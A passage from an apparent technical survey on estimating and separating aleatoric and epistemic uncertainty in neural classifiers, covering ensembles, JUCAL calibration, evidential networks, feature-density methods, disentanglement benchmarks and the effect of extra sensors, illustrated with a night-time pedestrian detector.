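For linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit noiseless data exactly, Young's formula for the ensemble's variance is α²‖Px‖². Here α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and Px is the part of the input x that is perpendicular to every training input. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct value, and developers choose α for other reasons. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% over a wide range of α, and it equalled the correct value only where α equalled τ.

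For linear models, an ensemble gets the size of the epistemic uncertainty wrong but ranks the inputs correctly, because its formula and the formula for the correct answer both contain ‖Px‖² and their ratio is the same for every input. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks optimisation in both cases is therefore too strong for these models. The ranking is enough for an alarm, but a team would have to reset the alarm threshold after any change to the training recipe, because a threshold that suited one starting scale would be wrong for another. Experiments are needed to establish whether the ranking holds in deep networks. Young says that practical ensembles fall between the two conditions, since developers stop training early and tune the starting scale, and that neither theorem applies to them directly. Ensemble members can be true samples from the posterior if their starting weights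 come from the prior and training stays anchored to those weights, but ordinary training does not do this.

### Calibrating both estimates together

In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) describe a method that uses held-out data to correct the scale of an ensemble's disagreement after training. They point out that this scale depends on batch size, learning rate, weight decay and starting weights, which developers usually choose without considering disagreement. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind the averaged prediction by one constant, which makes the ensemble more or less confident everywhere. It therefore can't fix an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar images and too confident on unfamiliar ones.

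JUCAL uses two constants. If f_m is the score from network m and f̄ the average score of all the networks, the corrected score is

[ f̄ + c₂ (f_m − f̄) ] / c₁

The constant c₁ makes every network more or less confident, which adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between networks, which adjusts the epistemic part. The software tries many pairs of values on the held-out data and keeps the pair with the lowest average loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class.

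Suppose two networks score "pedestrian" 2 and 4 points higher than "no pedestrian". Their pedestrian probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98, which average 0.93. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the differences become 0 and 6, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.998, and the average drops to 0.75. If both differences had been 3, the correction would have left the probability at 0.95.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL with ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each in a full and a 10% version, and on several sets of small images. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, it reduced the average loss by up to 15%. It also reduced the number of candidate classes needed to include the true one 99% of the time (99.9% for one dataset) by up to 20%. On most datasets and measures, an ensemble of five with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of fifty, whether uncalibrated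 or temperature-scaled, with about a tenth of the computation at runtime. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction left the ranking of inputs unchanged, whereas JUCAL improved it. Part of that gain doesn't need c₂, because applying a temperature to each network before averaging also improved the ranking, as measured by AUROC.

The corrected estimates also changed with the amount of training data, roughly as expected from the definitions. Training on all of the data instead of 10% lowered the epistemic estimate on all six tasks for ensembles of fifty and on five of the six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend.

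These figures come from what Heiss and colleagues call a preliminary version, which used large calibration sets and did not include object detection. The saving is also only in runtime. An algorithm picked the five models from a large pool that had taken another team 3,800 GPU hours to fine-tune. Fitting the two constants took a few minutes on ordinary processors.

For the pedestrian detector, JUCAL could correct the arbitrary scale in Young's second theorem, but only if the networks differ on some of the held-out images. If those images all show well-lit streets, as the training images do, the networks will mostly agree on them, and the images will provide little evidence of how far to stretch the disagreement on an unlit street. c₂ also cannot restore disagreement that has vanished, because any multiple of zero is zero. If ten networks all output 0.01 for the person in the dark coat, they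 will still agree after the correction, and the car will still have to run all ten on the image.

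## Can a single network estimate how much it does not know?

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten passes for every camera image, on a chip that may also find the lanes and plan the route. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) notes that ensembles have generally given the best uncertainty estimates, but that their memory and computation demands hinder their use in practical and mobile applications. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network and one pass. One approach trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities, and another measures how closely an image resembles the training images.

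### Evidence for each class

Evidential deep learning takes the first approach. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative number for each class. They call this number evidence, meaning the amount of support for that class. With K classes and evidence e_k for class k, the software computes

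α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

The α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean, p_k, is the ordinary prediction. The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

The table shows two outputs for the unlit street, with the classes "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The entropy formula splits the uncertainty as before, but averages over the Dirichlet distribution instead of over several networks.

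| Evidence | α | Mean probability of a pedestrian | u | Range holding 95% of the distribution | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | (51, 51) | 0.5 | 2/102 ≈ 0.02 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The first row is like a coin that came up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and the second is like a coin that came up heads in one of two. Softmax would output 0.5 for both. If the evidence measures what its name suggests, the first output indicates an ambiguous image and the second indicates a lack of training.

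The loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose is the squared error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution:

L = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² + Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

Here y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the distribution. For an image labelled "pedestrian", evidence of (50, 50) gives a loss of 0.505 and evidence of (1, 1) gives 0.6. At a fixed mean, more evidence always lowers this loss.

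To counteract this, they added a regulariser that penalises only evidence for wrong classes. It removes the evidence for the correct class and measures how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from a uniform one, which represents total ignorance. At full weight it adds 2.95 to the loss for (50, 50) but only 0.19 for (1, 1), so (1, 1) now has the lower loss. The weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a strong early penalty could leave the network with no evidence for images that it would otherwise have learned to classify.

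In one demonstration, a handwritten "1" was rotated step by step. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5 with high softmax confidence, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Evidential networks remain attractive mainly because they need little computation. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the single pass as an advantage over ensembles.

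### Why labels cannot teach the spread

An ordinary classifier can learn correct probabilities from labels alone. If 90 of 100 nearly identical images contain a person, the average squared error is lowest when the network outputs 0.9. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only at the true probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could be strictly proper for a second-order distribution.

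Suppose the best available knowledge about an image is a second-order distribution Q. To find the expected loss of an output, one draws a class probability from Q, draws a label with that probability, and averages the loss over many such draws. The chance that the label is "pedestrian" is then the mean of Q. The two distributions in the table have the same mean, so every output has the same expected loss under both. The same output is therefore best for both, and no loss can favor the correct answer in both cases.

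Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem. Under either of two sets of conditions, the correct distribution cannot be even one of several equally good outputs. The squared error of the mean prediction appears to be a counterexample when there are two classes, but it ignores the spread of the distribution and so is useless for learning epistemic uncertainty. Their explanation doesn't depend on this case. Learning a distribution over probabilities would require a sample of probabilities, but training supplies only labels, and each image has just one true probability. They conclude that learning such a distribution requires a prior, as in Bayesian statistics, and that the prior then influences the amount of epistemic uncertainty.

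Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing an evidential network's spread with a reference, obtained by retraining an ordinary network on many fresh training sets of the same size and recording how much its prediction for a given input varies. They retrained the ordinary network 100 times in a simulation with one input variable and two classes, where the training data covered only half of the input range. Without a regulariser, the evidential network gave almost no spread, and its evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A regulariser with a weight of 0.01 widened the spread, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data.

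Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as setting an "uncertainty budget" because its weight fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples. They prove that, for any source of data, the learned distribution is wrong for some weight and some input. A well-chosen weight might still work, but in their simulation the distance from the reference stayed relatively high at all six weights they tried.

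Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated what the training converges to. For several common losses that use the logarithm of the predicted probability, a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data ends up with

α_k = 1 + π_k / λ

where π_k is the true probability of class k for the image. The evidence for a class is therefore its true probability divided by the weight of the regulariser. For an image that contains a pedestrian half the time, a weight of 0.01 gives evidence of (50, 50) and a weight of 0.5 gives (1, 1). Both rows of the table can come from the same images, and the number of images does not appear in the formula.

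The squared-error loss has the same weakness, though no such simple formula. If half of a set of identical images contain a person and the evidence is equal for both classes, the loss of Sensoy and colleagues is lowest at about 24 units of evidence per class when the penalty weight is 0.01, and at about 0.12 units when it is 1.

Shen and colleagues confirmed the pattern on real data. As the training set grew, accuracy improved but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with the regulariser's weight, although it should depend only on the data. So a team that added thousands of night-time images to the pedestrian detector's training set could not use the epistemic estimate to check whether the images had helped.

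Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single set of weights without accounting for how the weights might have differed. They train many ordinary networks on different subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The final network still needs only one pass, though training takes more computation. In their tests, it ranked unfamiliar and misclassified images better than most other evidential methods, particularly on a dataset with 100 classes.

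### Evidence as a score for ranking

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method as a form of Bayesian updating. If a Dirichlet distribution describes what is known about a coin, each toss adds 1 to the parameter for the side that came up. They interpret the network's evidence as a count of this kind, except that the network predicts the count from the image instead of getting it from real observations. They also show that, when S is large, the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is close to (K − 1)/(2S), so it shrinks roughly in proportion to u.

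This gives u a meaning but does not answer the objection. Liu and colleagues agree that u may not fall to zero even with unlimited data. They also assume that the trained weights are exactly right, so their calculation leaves out uncertainty about the weights, which an ensemble is meant to measure.

Other researchers accept the criticism and continue to use the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on predicting which search results people click, treats the output as a useful heuristic and uses a regulariser and early stopping to keep the distribution from shrinking to a point. Jürgens and colleagues observe that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative uncertainty values, which probably explains why evidential networks often do well at it. Shen and colleagues found that this detection improved as they lowered the regulariser's weight from 0.1 to 0.0001, and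 they think the method is better understood as a detector of unfamiliar inputs than as a measure of uncertainty.

An alarm in the car could work on that basis, as with an ensemble, if the team reset the alarm's threshold after any change to the regulariser's weight. But the team could not take evidence of (1, 1) to mean that the training set held about two similar images.

### Calibration of the spread

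In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes epistemic calibration, a test for second-order predictions. The ordinary calibration check groups images by their averaged prediction, while Hoarau groups them by the full second-order distribution and checks whether the share of positive labels in each group equals the distribution's mean.

Suppose an ensemble's average output is 0.7 on each of 200 images. On 100 of these images, every network outputs 0.7, and all of them contain a pedestrian. On the other 100, half of the networks output 0.9 and half output 0.5, and only 40 images contain a pedestrian. Overall, 70% of the images contain a pedestrian, so the ensemble passes the ordinary check. It fails Hoarau's check in both groups. In the group where the networks disagree, the variance of their outputs is 0.04, but the average squared distance between those outputs and the true rate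 of 0.4 is 0.13. An epistemically calibrated model would have the same value for both. Hoarau's error measure averages the difference between the two quantities over all groups.

He applied the measure to features of small photographs, in ten tasks that each separated one class from the rest. Dropout and a variant that disables random connections instead of units scored well. Random forests (collections of decision trees) scored worst among the methods that suit the test. The main experiments included no evidential network.

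The test could not settle the argument about evidential networks anyway. If half of the images in a group contain a pedestrian, evidence of (50, 50) and evidence of (1, 1) both pass, because both have a mean of 0.5. An ordinary calibrated network that always reports zero epistemic uncertainty also passes. Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean already provides. An alarm based on the spread can therefore predict errors better than one based on the averaged probability only if the model is not epistemically calibrated.

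### Distance from the training images

Distance-based methods use a network's features instead of its class probabilities. Features are the numbers, typically a few hundred or a few thousand, from which the last layer computes the class scores. Each image's features define a point in a space with that many dimensions, and engineers can record where the training images lie.

A method that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with the same covariance matrix Σ for every class. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features z to each class mean μ_k:

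d_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This distance is measured in standard deviations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an independent one has a standard deviation of 5, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 along the first but 1 along the second. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, the method needed several additions to get competitive results, including small changes to the input and tuning on a set of unfamiliar images.

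Deep deterministic uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, gives each class its own covariance matrix and adds up the class densities at the new point. A low density means that few training images had similar features, so the method treats it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the softmax output. Density fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty better than evidence does, since adding similar images to the training set raises the density at that point. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets of a handwritten digit dataset, the density rose and the softmax entropy stayed about the same.

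The softmax entropy is meaningful only after the density has shown that the input is familiar. The entropy was high on ambiguous digits, as it should be. On pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, it could be low, high or anything in between, and it differed between networks trained on the same data. Some related methods cannot separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. One of them, DUQ, uses the distance to the nearest class centre, so an ambiguous image halfway between two centres looks the same as an unfamiliar one. *probly* (2026), a paper on an uncertainty software library, likewise describes DUQ as giving a single measure of total uncertainty.

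Mukhoti and colleagues found that density in a single network distinguished familiar from unfamiliar photographs about as well as an ensemble of five networks, after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For photographs of house numbers, density had an AUROC of 97.9%, against 94.4% for softmax entropy and 97.7% for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training set, the figures were 91.3%, 89.4% and 92.1%.

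### When a strange input gets familiar features

These results depend on the features. Training rewards features that separate the listed classes, and nothing stops the network from discarding other information. An unfamiliar input can then have features similar to those of a familiar class, a problem called feature collapse. The density method then fails in the same way as last-layer Laplace. If a dark coat has the features of bare road, it gets a high density and so a low epistemic estimate. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates the effect on a simple problem, where a model with an unconstrained feature extractor had low uncertainty even far from its training data.

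The usual countermeasure limits how much the features can compress or stretch differences between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here f turns an input into features, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Developers approximate this condition with residual connections, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the correction can change. If the correction changes at most half as fast as the input, it can cancel at most half of any difference between two inputs. After ten such layers, at least 1/1024 of the difference remains.

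Because the evidential loss does not determine how much evidence a network assigns to inputs unlike any in training, *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds feature density to an evidential network that uses spectral normalisation. Results for such combinations are mixed. Shen and colleagues tested two other evidential methods that use density and found no clear advantage over a plain evidential method. They also found that the density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

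A detector that condenses a million pixel values into a few hundred features has to discard most differences between images, so the limits on compression cannot hold for all of them. Even where the limits hold, they preserve a difference only in proportion to its size in the input. A deer in daylight changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, but a dark coat on an unlit road changes only a few hundred slightly. The features may then barely change, and the density can stay as high as for an empty road.

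## Do the estimates separate the two kinds in practice?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the developers of each method, and much of it from small problems. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) runs the same tests on nineteen methods using two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. One method had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, leaving eighteen there. All the ImageNet models started from the same type of pretrained network and trained for another 50 passes through the data, with five random seeds each.

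Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For each method, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two parts over all test images. This correlation is 1 if both parts rank the images in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Corrupting the test images, which should raise mainly the epistemic part, barely lowered the ImageNet correlations. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same coupling between the two parts in models that classify every pixel.

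The two estimates tend to fall together partly because both are computed from the same scores. If half of an ensemble scores "pedestrian" 1 point higher than "no pedestrian" and the other half scores it 1 point lower, the probabilities of "pedestrian" are 0.73 and 0.27, which gives 0.84 bits of aleatoric and 0.16 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the two halves instead score "pedestrian" 5 and 3 points higher, they still differ by 2 points, but the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, and the estimates fall to 0.17 and 0.01 bits. Softmax flattens the differences between networks when their predictions are confident, so the epistemic estimate shrinks along with the aleatoric one.

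### How much correlation is unavoidable?

Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a network has less chance to learn them. To estimate this overlap, Mucsányi and colleagues used a version of ImageNet in which several people labelled each image, and took the entropy of their votes as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They compared it with a closely related epistemic measure, the average distance of the sampled predictions from their centre. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute the correlations above 0.78 to the decomposition formulas. They also found that pairing the Mahalanobis distance with the softmax output of an ordinary network gave two scores with a correlation of only 0.15.

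The true overlap may be larger than 0.45, because the votes are an imprecise measure and noise in them may lower all these figures. Almost every method's best estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the votes, so scores chosen to match human disagreement did hardly better than the epistemic measure. De Jong and colleagues add that people may disagree about an image because its identifying features are hard to find, which is a lack of knowledge rather than an ambiguity.

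The pair with a correlation of 0.15 has a different weakness. Mucsányi and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty by mixing ordinary photographs with corrupted copies and checking whether each score was higher for the copies. The Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method trained on corruptions of exactly that severity, and it lost its advantage when the severity was one level higher. Deep deterministic uncertainty, the density method that matched an ensemble in its developers' tests, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. A low correlation therefore shows that two scores differ, but not that each measures its own kind of uncertainty under conditions it was not prepared for.

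Each part from the entropy formula also worked well on the task meant for the other. The aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic part predicted human disagreement notably well.

### Changing one kind at a time

De Jong and colleagues argue that correlation between the two estimates is the wrong test of whether they are separate. If blurred images are also rare in the training set, perfect estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty will correlate. Checking only that each estimate rises with its own kind is not enough either, because a method that reported total uncertainty under both names would pass. They require each estimate to be consistent, meaning that it follows its own kind, and orthogonal, meaning that it does not follow the other kind beyond what the true overlap explains.

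Nobody can observe the true uncertainties directly, so de Jong and colleagues changed them through the training data. In one experiment they retrained each model on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100%, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty. The other is the label-swapping experiment, which should affect only aleatoric uncertainty. They used the loss of accuracy as the measure of how much the true uncertainty had grown, and correlated each estimate's average over the test set with it. Their error metric combines the four correlations:

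error = ¼ ( |ρ(a, labels) − 1| + |ρ(e, data) − 1| + |ρ(a, data)| + |ρ(e, labels)| )

Here a and e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and ρ is an estimate's correlation with lost accuracy in the experiment that changes the labels or the amount of data. A perfect method scores 0. A method that used total uncertainty for both estimates would score 0.5 if that total correlated perfectly with lost accuracy.

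That 0.5 is a benchmark for their results on four small datasets (two of images, one of wine measurements and one of brain signals). When the model predicted noise on its scores, the average error was between 0.51 and 0.73 depending on the method for sampling networks, so the split was no better than reporting the total twice. The entropy formula did better, with average errors of 0.43 for ensembles of ten and 0.36 for Flipout, a method that adds random perturbations to the weights.

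Most of the remaining error came from poor orthogonality. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell as the training set shrank. By analogy, a pedestrian detector trained on few night-time images could have a lower aleatoric estimate than one trained on many, even though the street is equally dark for both.

In three of four cases in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2023), the aleatoric estimate moved the other way, starting high and falling as the training set grew. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for proportionally more passes over small training sets, and showed on a toy problem that networks without this adjustment underfit and have a higher aleatoric estimate.

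For ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks from random starting weights. The table shows the size of each correlation, with the ideal value in brackets.

| Estimate | Changing the amount of data | Shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 (1) | 0.015 (0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.947 (0) | 0.999 (1) |

The epistemic estimate passes both tests. The aleatoric estimate correlates almost perfectly with label noise, but it also varies with the amount of training data, which should not affect it. The experiments used only four amounts of data, four levels of label noise and a single run to save computation. A correlation over four points can be near zero by chance or because the estimate rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, four steps gave a combined error within about 0.05 of the value from ten steps, but this supports the combined error more than any single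 entry in the table.

These results are compatible with those of Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared images within one trained model, whereas De Jong and colleagues compared test-set averages between retrained models. Shuffling labels can raise the average aleatoric estimate without changing the average epistemic estimate, even if the same images have the highest values of both in every model. De Jong and colleagues accept that a good result on averages does not guarantee the separation for individual images that a car needs. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, provide 13 partly synthetic datasets for testing separation on individual images. The datasets have known posteriors, so researchers can calculate the correct uncertainties.

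Pretraining can also make the two estimates harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate was very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the other kind of uncertainty. The error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Toure and Stephens (2026) found the same effect in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They shuffled labels and divided the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. The ratio stayed below 0.05 when they trained a whole low-rank Bayesian network, but was between 0.74 and 1.97 when they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian final part.

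Both teams suggest that pretraining contributed to the high correlations in the benchmark. It can't fully explain them, because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark's model was trained from scratch, according to de Jong and colleagues. But developers often build detectors on pretrained networks, so they should not assume that the better results for networks trained from scratch apply to their own.

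### Limits of the entropy formula

Some problems would remain even with perfect training. With two classes, the total uncertainty is at most 1 bit. The total is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, so an input with 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty must get an epistemic estimate of zero. De Jong and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data that get noisier towards the right. The epistemic estimate rose beyond the training data on the clean left side, as it should, but not on the noisy right side. Similarly, a faint shape on a type of street missing from the training set could get an epistemic estimate of zero if every network outputs 0.5.

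Wimmer and colleagues derive the conflict by considering a model that has seen no data, which should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If these two have the same maximum and total uncertainty is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the outcome is as random as a coin toss. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

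They also argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions, not ignorance. If every pedestrian probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.72. If 0 and 1 are the only possibilities and are equally plausible, the epistemic part is 1 bit, although this model has already ruled out everything in between. The epistemic part also depends on where the predictions lie. It is 0.039 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.043 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85.

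A small ensemble also limits the epistemic estimate, because the mutual information from M networks cannot exceed log₂ M bits. For three networks the limit is 1.58 bits, whereas the aleatoric part can reach almost 10 bits with a thousand classes. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) analyses which combinations of the two parts a finite ensemble can reach. It also cites a 2024 finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that the epistemic part can become small as networks get larger, even when training data are scarce.

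### Newer measures

Some proposals avoid calculating both estimates from the same output. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate sets of weights, training the epistemic estimate on the model's reducible error and the aleatoric estimate on lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without harming predictions. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that its epistemic estimate followed prediction errors while its aleatoric estimate did not. These results may not carry over to other data. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, the 2024 evaluation framework ValUES showed that separation on simulated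 data did not consistently transfer to real data.

Toure and Stephens keep mutual information but divide it among the classes. The contribution of class k is approximately

C_k = σ_k² / (2 μ_k)

where μ_k is the average probability of that class over the sampled networks and σ_k² is its variance. The contributions add up to roughly the mutual information. Dividing by the average matters for classes that seem unlikely. If the networks' pedestrian probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05, the contribution is 0.0025 when the average is 0.5 but 0.025 when the average is 0.05. A team could therefore set an alarm on the pedestrian class alone, and the alarm would respond to disagreement even where the averaged prediction is an empty road.

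They tested the measure on 7,948 photographs of retinas, where missing a serious grade of disease is much worse than a false alarm. The system set aside the 20% of images with the highest uncertainty and classified the rest. It classified 33.9% of the remaining serious cases as safe when it ranked images by mutual information, and 30.2% when it ranked them by the largest contribution from a serious grade. The advantage was larger across all possible shares of images set aside, but it almost disappeared when they sampled networks with dropout. With dropout, the best score was a different one that also checks whether the sampled networks shift probability between a safe and a serious grade. They conclude that the method for sampling networks matters at least as much as the measure.

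### What a high value means

Suppose the ensemble gives a dark shape a high epistemic estimate and a low aleatoric one. The networks are then confident but disagree, so at least some of them must be wrong. An analyst can infer that training left a gap for this kind of image, even if the formula does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in general. The two estimates are highly correlated, so this pattern is uncommon.

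More often both estimates are high. The analyst can then tell that the image is difficult for this ensemble, but not whether the cause is weak light or too few dark coats in the training set. More training images might still help when the aleatoric estimate is high, because unfamiliar objects raise it too. When de Jong and colleagues left one class out of training, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate distinguished that class from the others with an average AUROC of 0.743, against 0.741 for the epistemic estimate. The AUROC of a useful aleatoric estimate should have been near 0.5.

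The team can test this for its own detector by repeating the data experiment. It would train the detector on half of the night-time images and then on all of them, and each time count the people in dark coats that the detector misses in a fixed test set. If the larger training set reduces the misses, at least part of the uncertainty was epistemic. If it doesn't, the images may be ambiguous, or the added ones may have been too similar to the others to improve the networks.

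## How do sensors and operating conditions change what counts as irreducible?

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs and conditions, so a different sensor might remove it even though more training images cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a learning problem by its inputs, its possible outputs, its candidate models, and the joint probability of inputs and outputs. Adding a thermal camera to a car changes the inputs, and changing the operating design domain changes the probabilities. Uncertainty that is aleatoric in one setting may therefore be epistemic in another.

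### What a second sensor can remove

Let X be the camera image, Z a reading from a thermal camera, and Y the answer to whether a pedestrian is in the lane. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is how uncertain someone who knew the true probabilities would still be, on average, after seeing the image. A further reading cannot increase it:

H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X) − I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X)

The term I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between the answer and the thermal reading once the image is known. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard result to argue that engineers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by collecting a new kind of data about the same case.

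Suppose a dark image leaves the probability of a pedestrian at 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A thermal camera shows a warm shape for 95% of pedestrians and for 5% of empty lanes, whatever the ordinary image looks like. A warm reading then moves the probability to 95%, and a cold one moves it to 5%. Either way 0.29 bits remain, so 0.71 bits of the uncertainty were irreducible only because of the choice of sensor.

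The inequality holds on average, so a single reading can make the detector less certain. If the image puts the probability of a pedestrian at 1% (0.08 bits of uncertainty), a warm reading raises it to 16% (0.64 bits). That increase is useful because the car would otherwise have treated the lane as empty. Averaged over warm and cold readings, the uncertainty falls from 0.08 to 0.04 bits.

### The price in training data

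The inequality applies to the true probabilities, but a network has to learn them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding inputs generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

A simple counting model shows the size of the effect. Suppose developers sort 2,000 labelled night images into 20 groups of 100 similar images and estimate the pedestrian rate in each group. If they also sort by ten levels of thermal reading, they get 200 groups of about ten. For a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimate grows from 5 to 16 percentage points. With two classes, the epistemic uncertainty is roughly 0.72/n bits for a group of n images, so it rises from 0.007 to 0.07 bits. The rise should be smaller for a neural network, which shares what it learns between similar groups. The thermal camera in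 this example is still well worth having. However, a sensor that reduced aleatoric uncertainty by only 0.03 bits would leave the detector more uncertain than before until the team had collected more data.

The team also cannot fully reuse its old camera images, because they have no matching thermal readings. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) adds that fusion, or combining several sensors, requires buying the extra sensors and calibrating them as pairs. It also describes a cheaper use of thermal images, in which researchers trained with both kinds of image and then distilled the result into a network that needs only the ordinary camera. Because the car's inputs stay the same, the thermal images can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

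### The same image on different streets

The probability of a pedestrian also depends on how often pedestrians appear where the car drives. Suppose a faint shape is three times as likely to appear in the image when a pedestrian is there as when the lane is empty. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the image by three:

| Scenes with a pedestrian in the lane | Odds before the image | Odds after the image | Probability | Entropy |
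|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 0.19 bits |
| 30% | 30 to 70 | 90 to 70 | 56% | 0.99 bits |

The pixels and the camera are the same in both rows, but aleatoric uncertainty is five times as high in one operating design domain as in the other. A narrower domain can have more aleatoric uncertainty than a broader one. For example, a shuttle that serves only busy shopping streets has a narrower domain than a car that drives everywhere, but a larger share of its scenes are like those in the second row.

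Knowing the type of street works like an extra sensor. If the two types are equally common and the detector cannot tell which one it is on, the faint shape gives a probability of 35%, which is 0.94 bits of uncertainty. With a map, the average uncertainty for this image falls to 0.68 bits.

A detector learns the pedestrian rate of its training set. If that rate was 30% and the car then drives on streets where it is 1%, the detector outputs 56% where 3% is correct, and the car brakes too often. The opposite mismatch is dangerous because a detector trained at 1% outputs 3% on a street where the rate is 30% and the correct figure is 56%, and its aleatoric estimate is a misleadingly low 0.19 bits.

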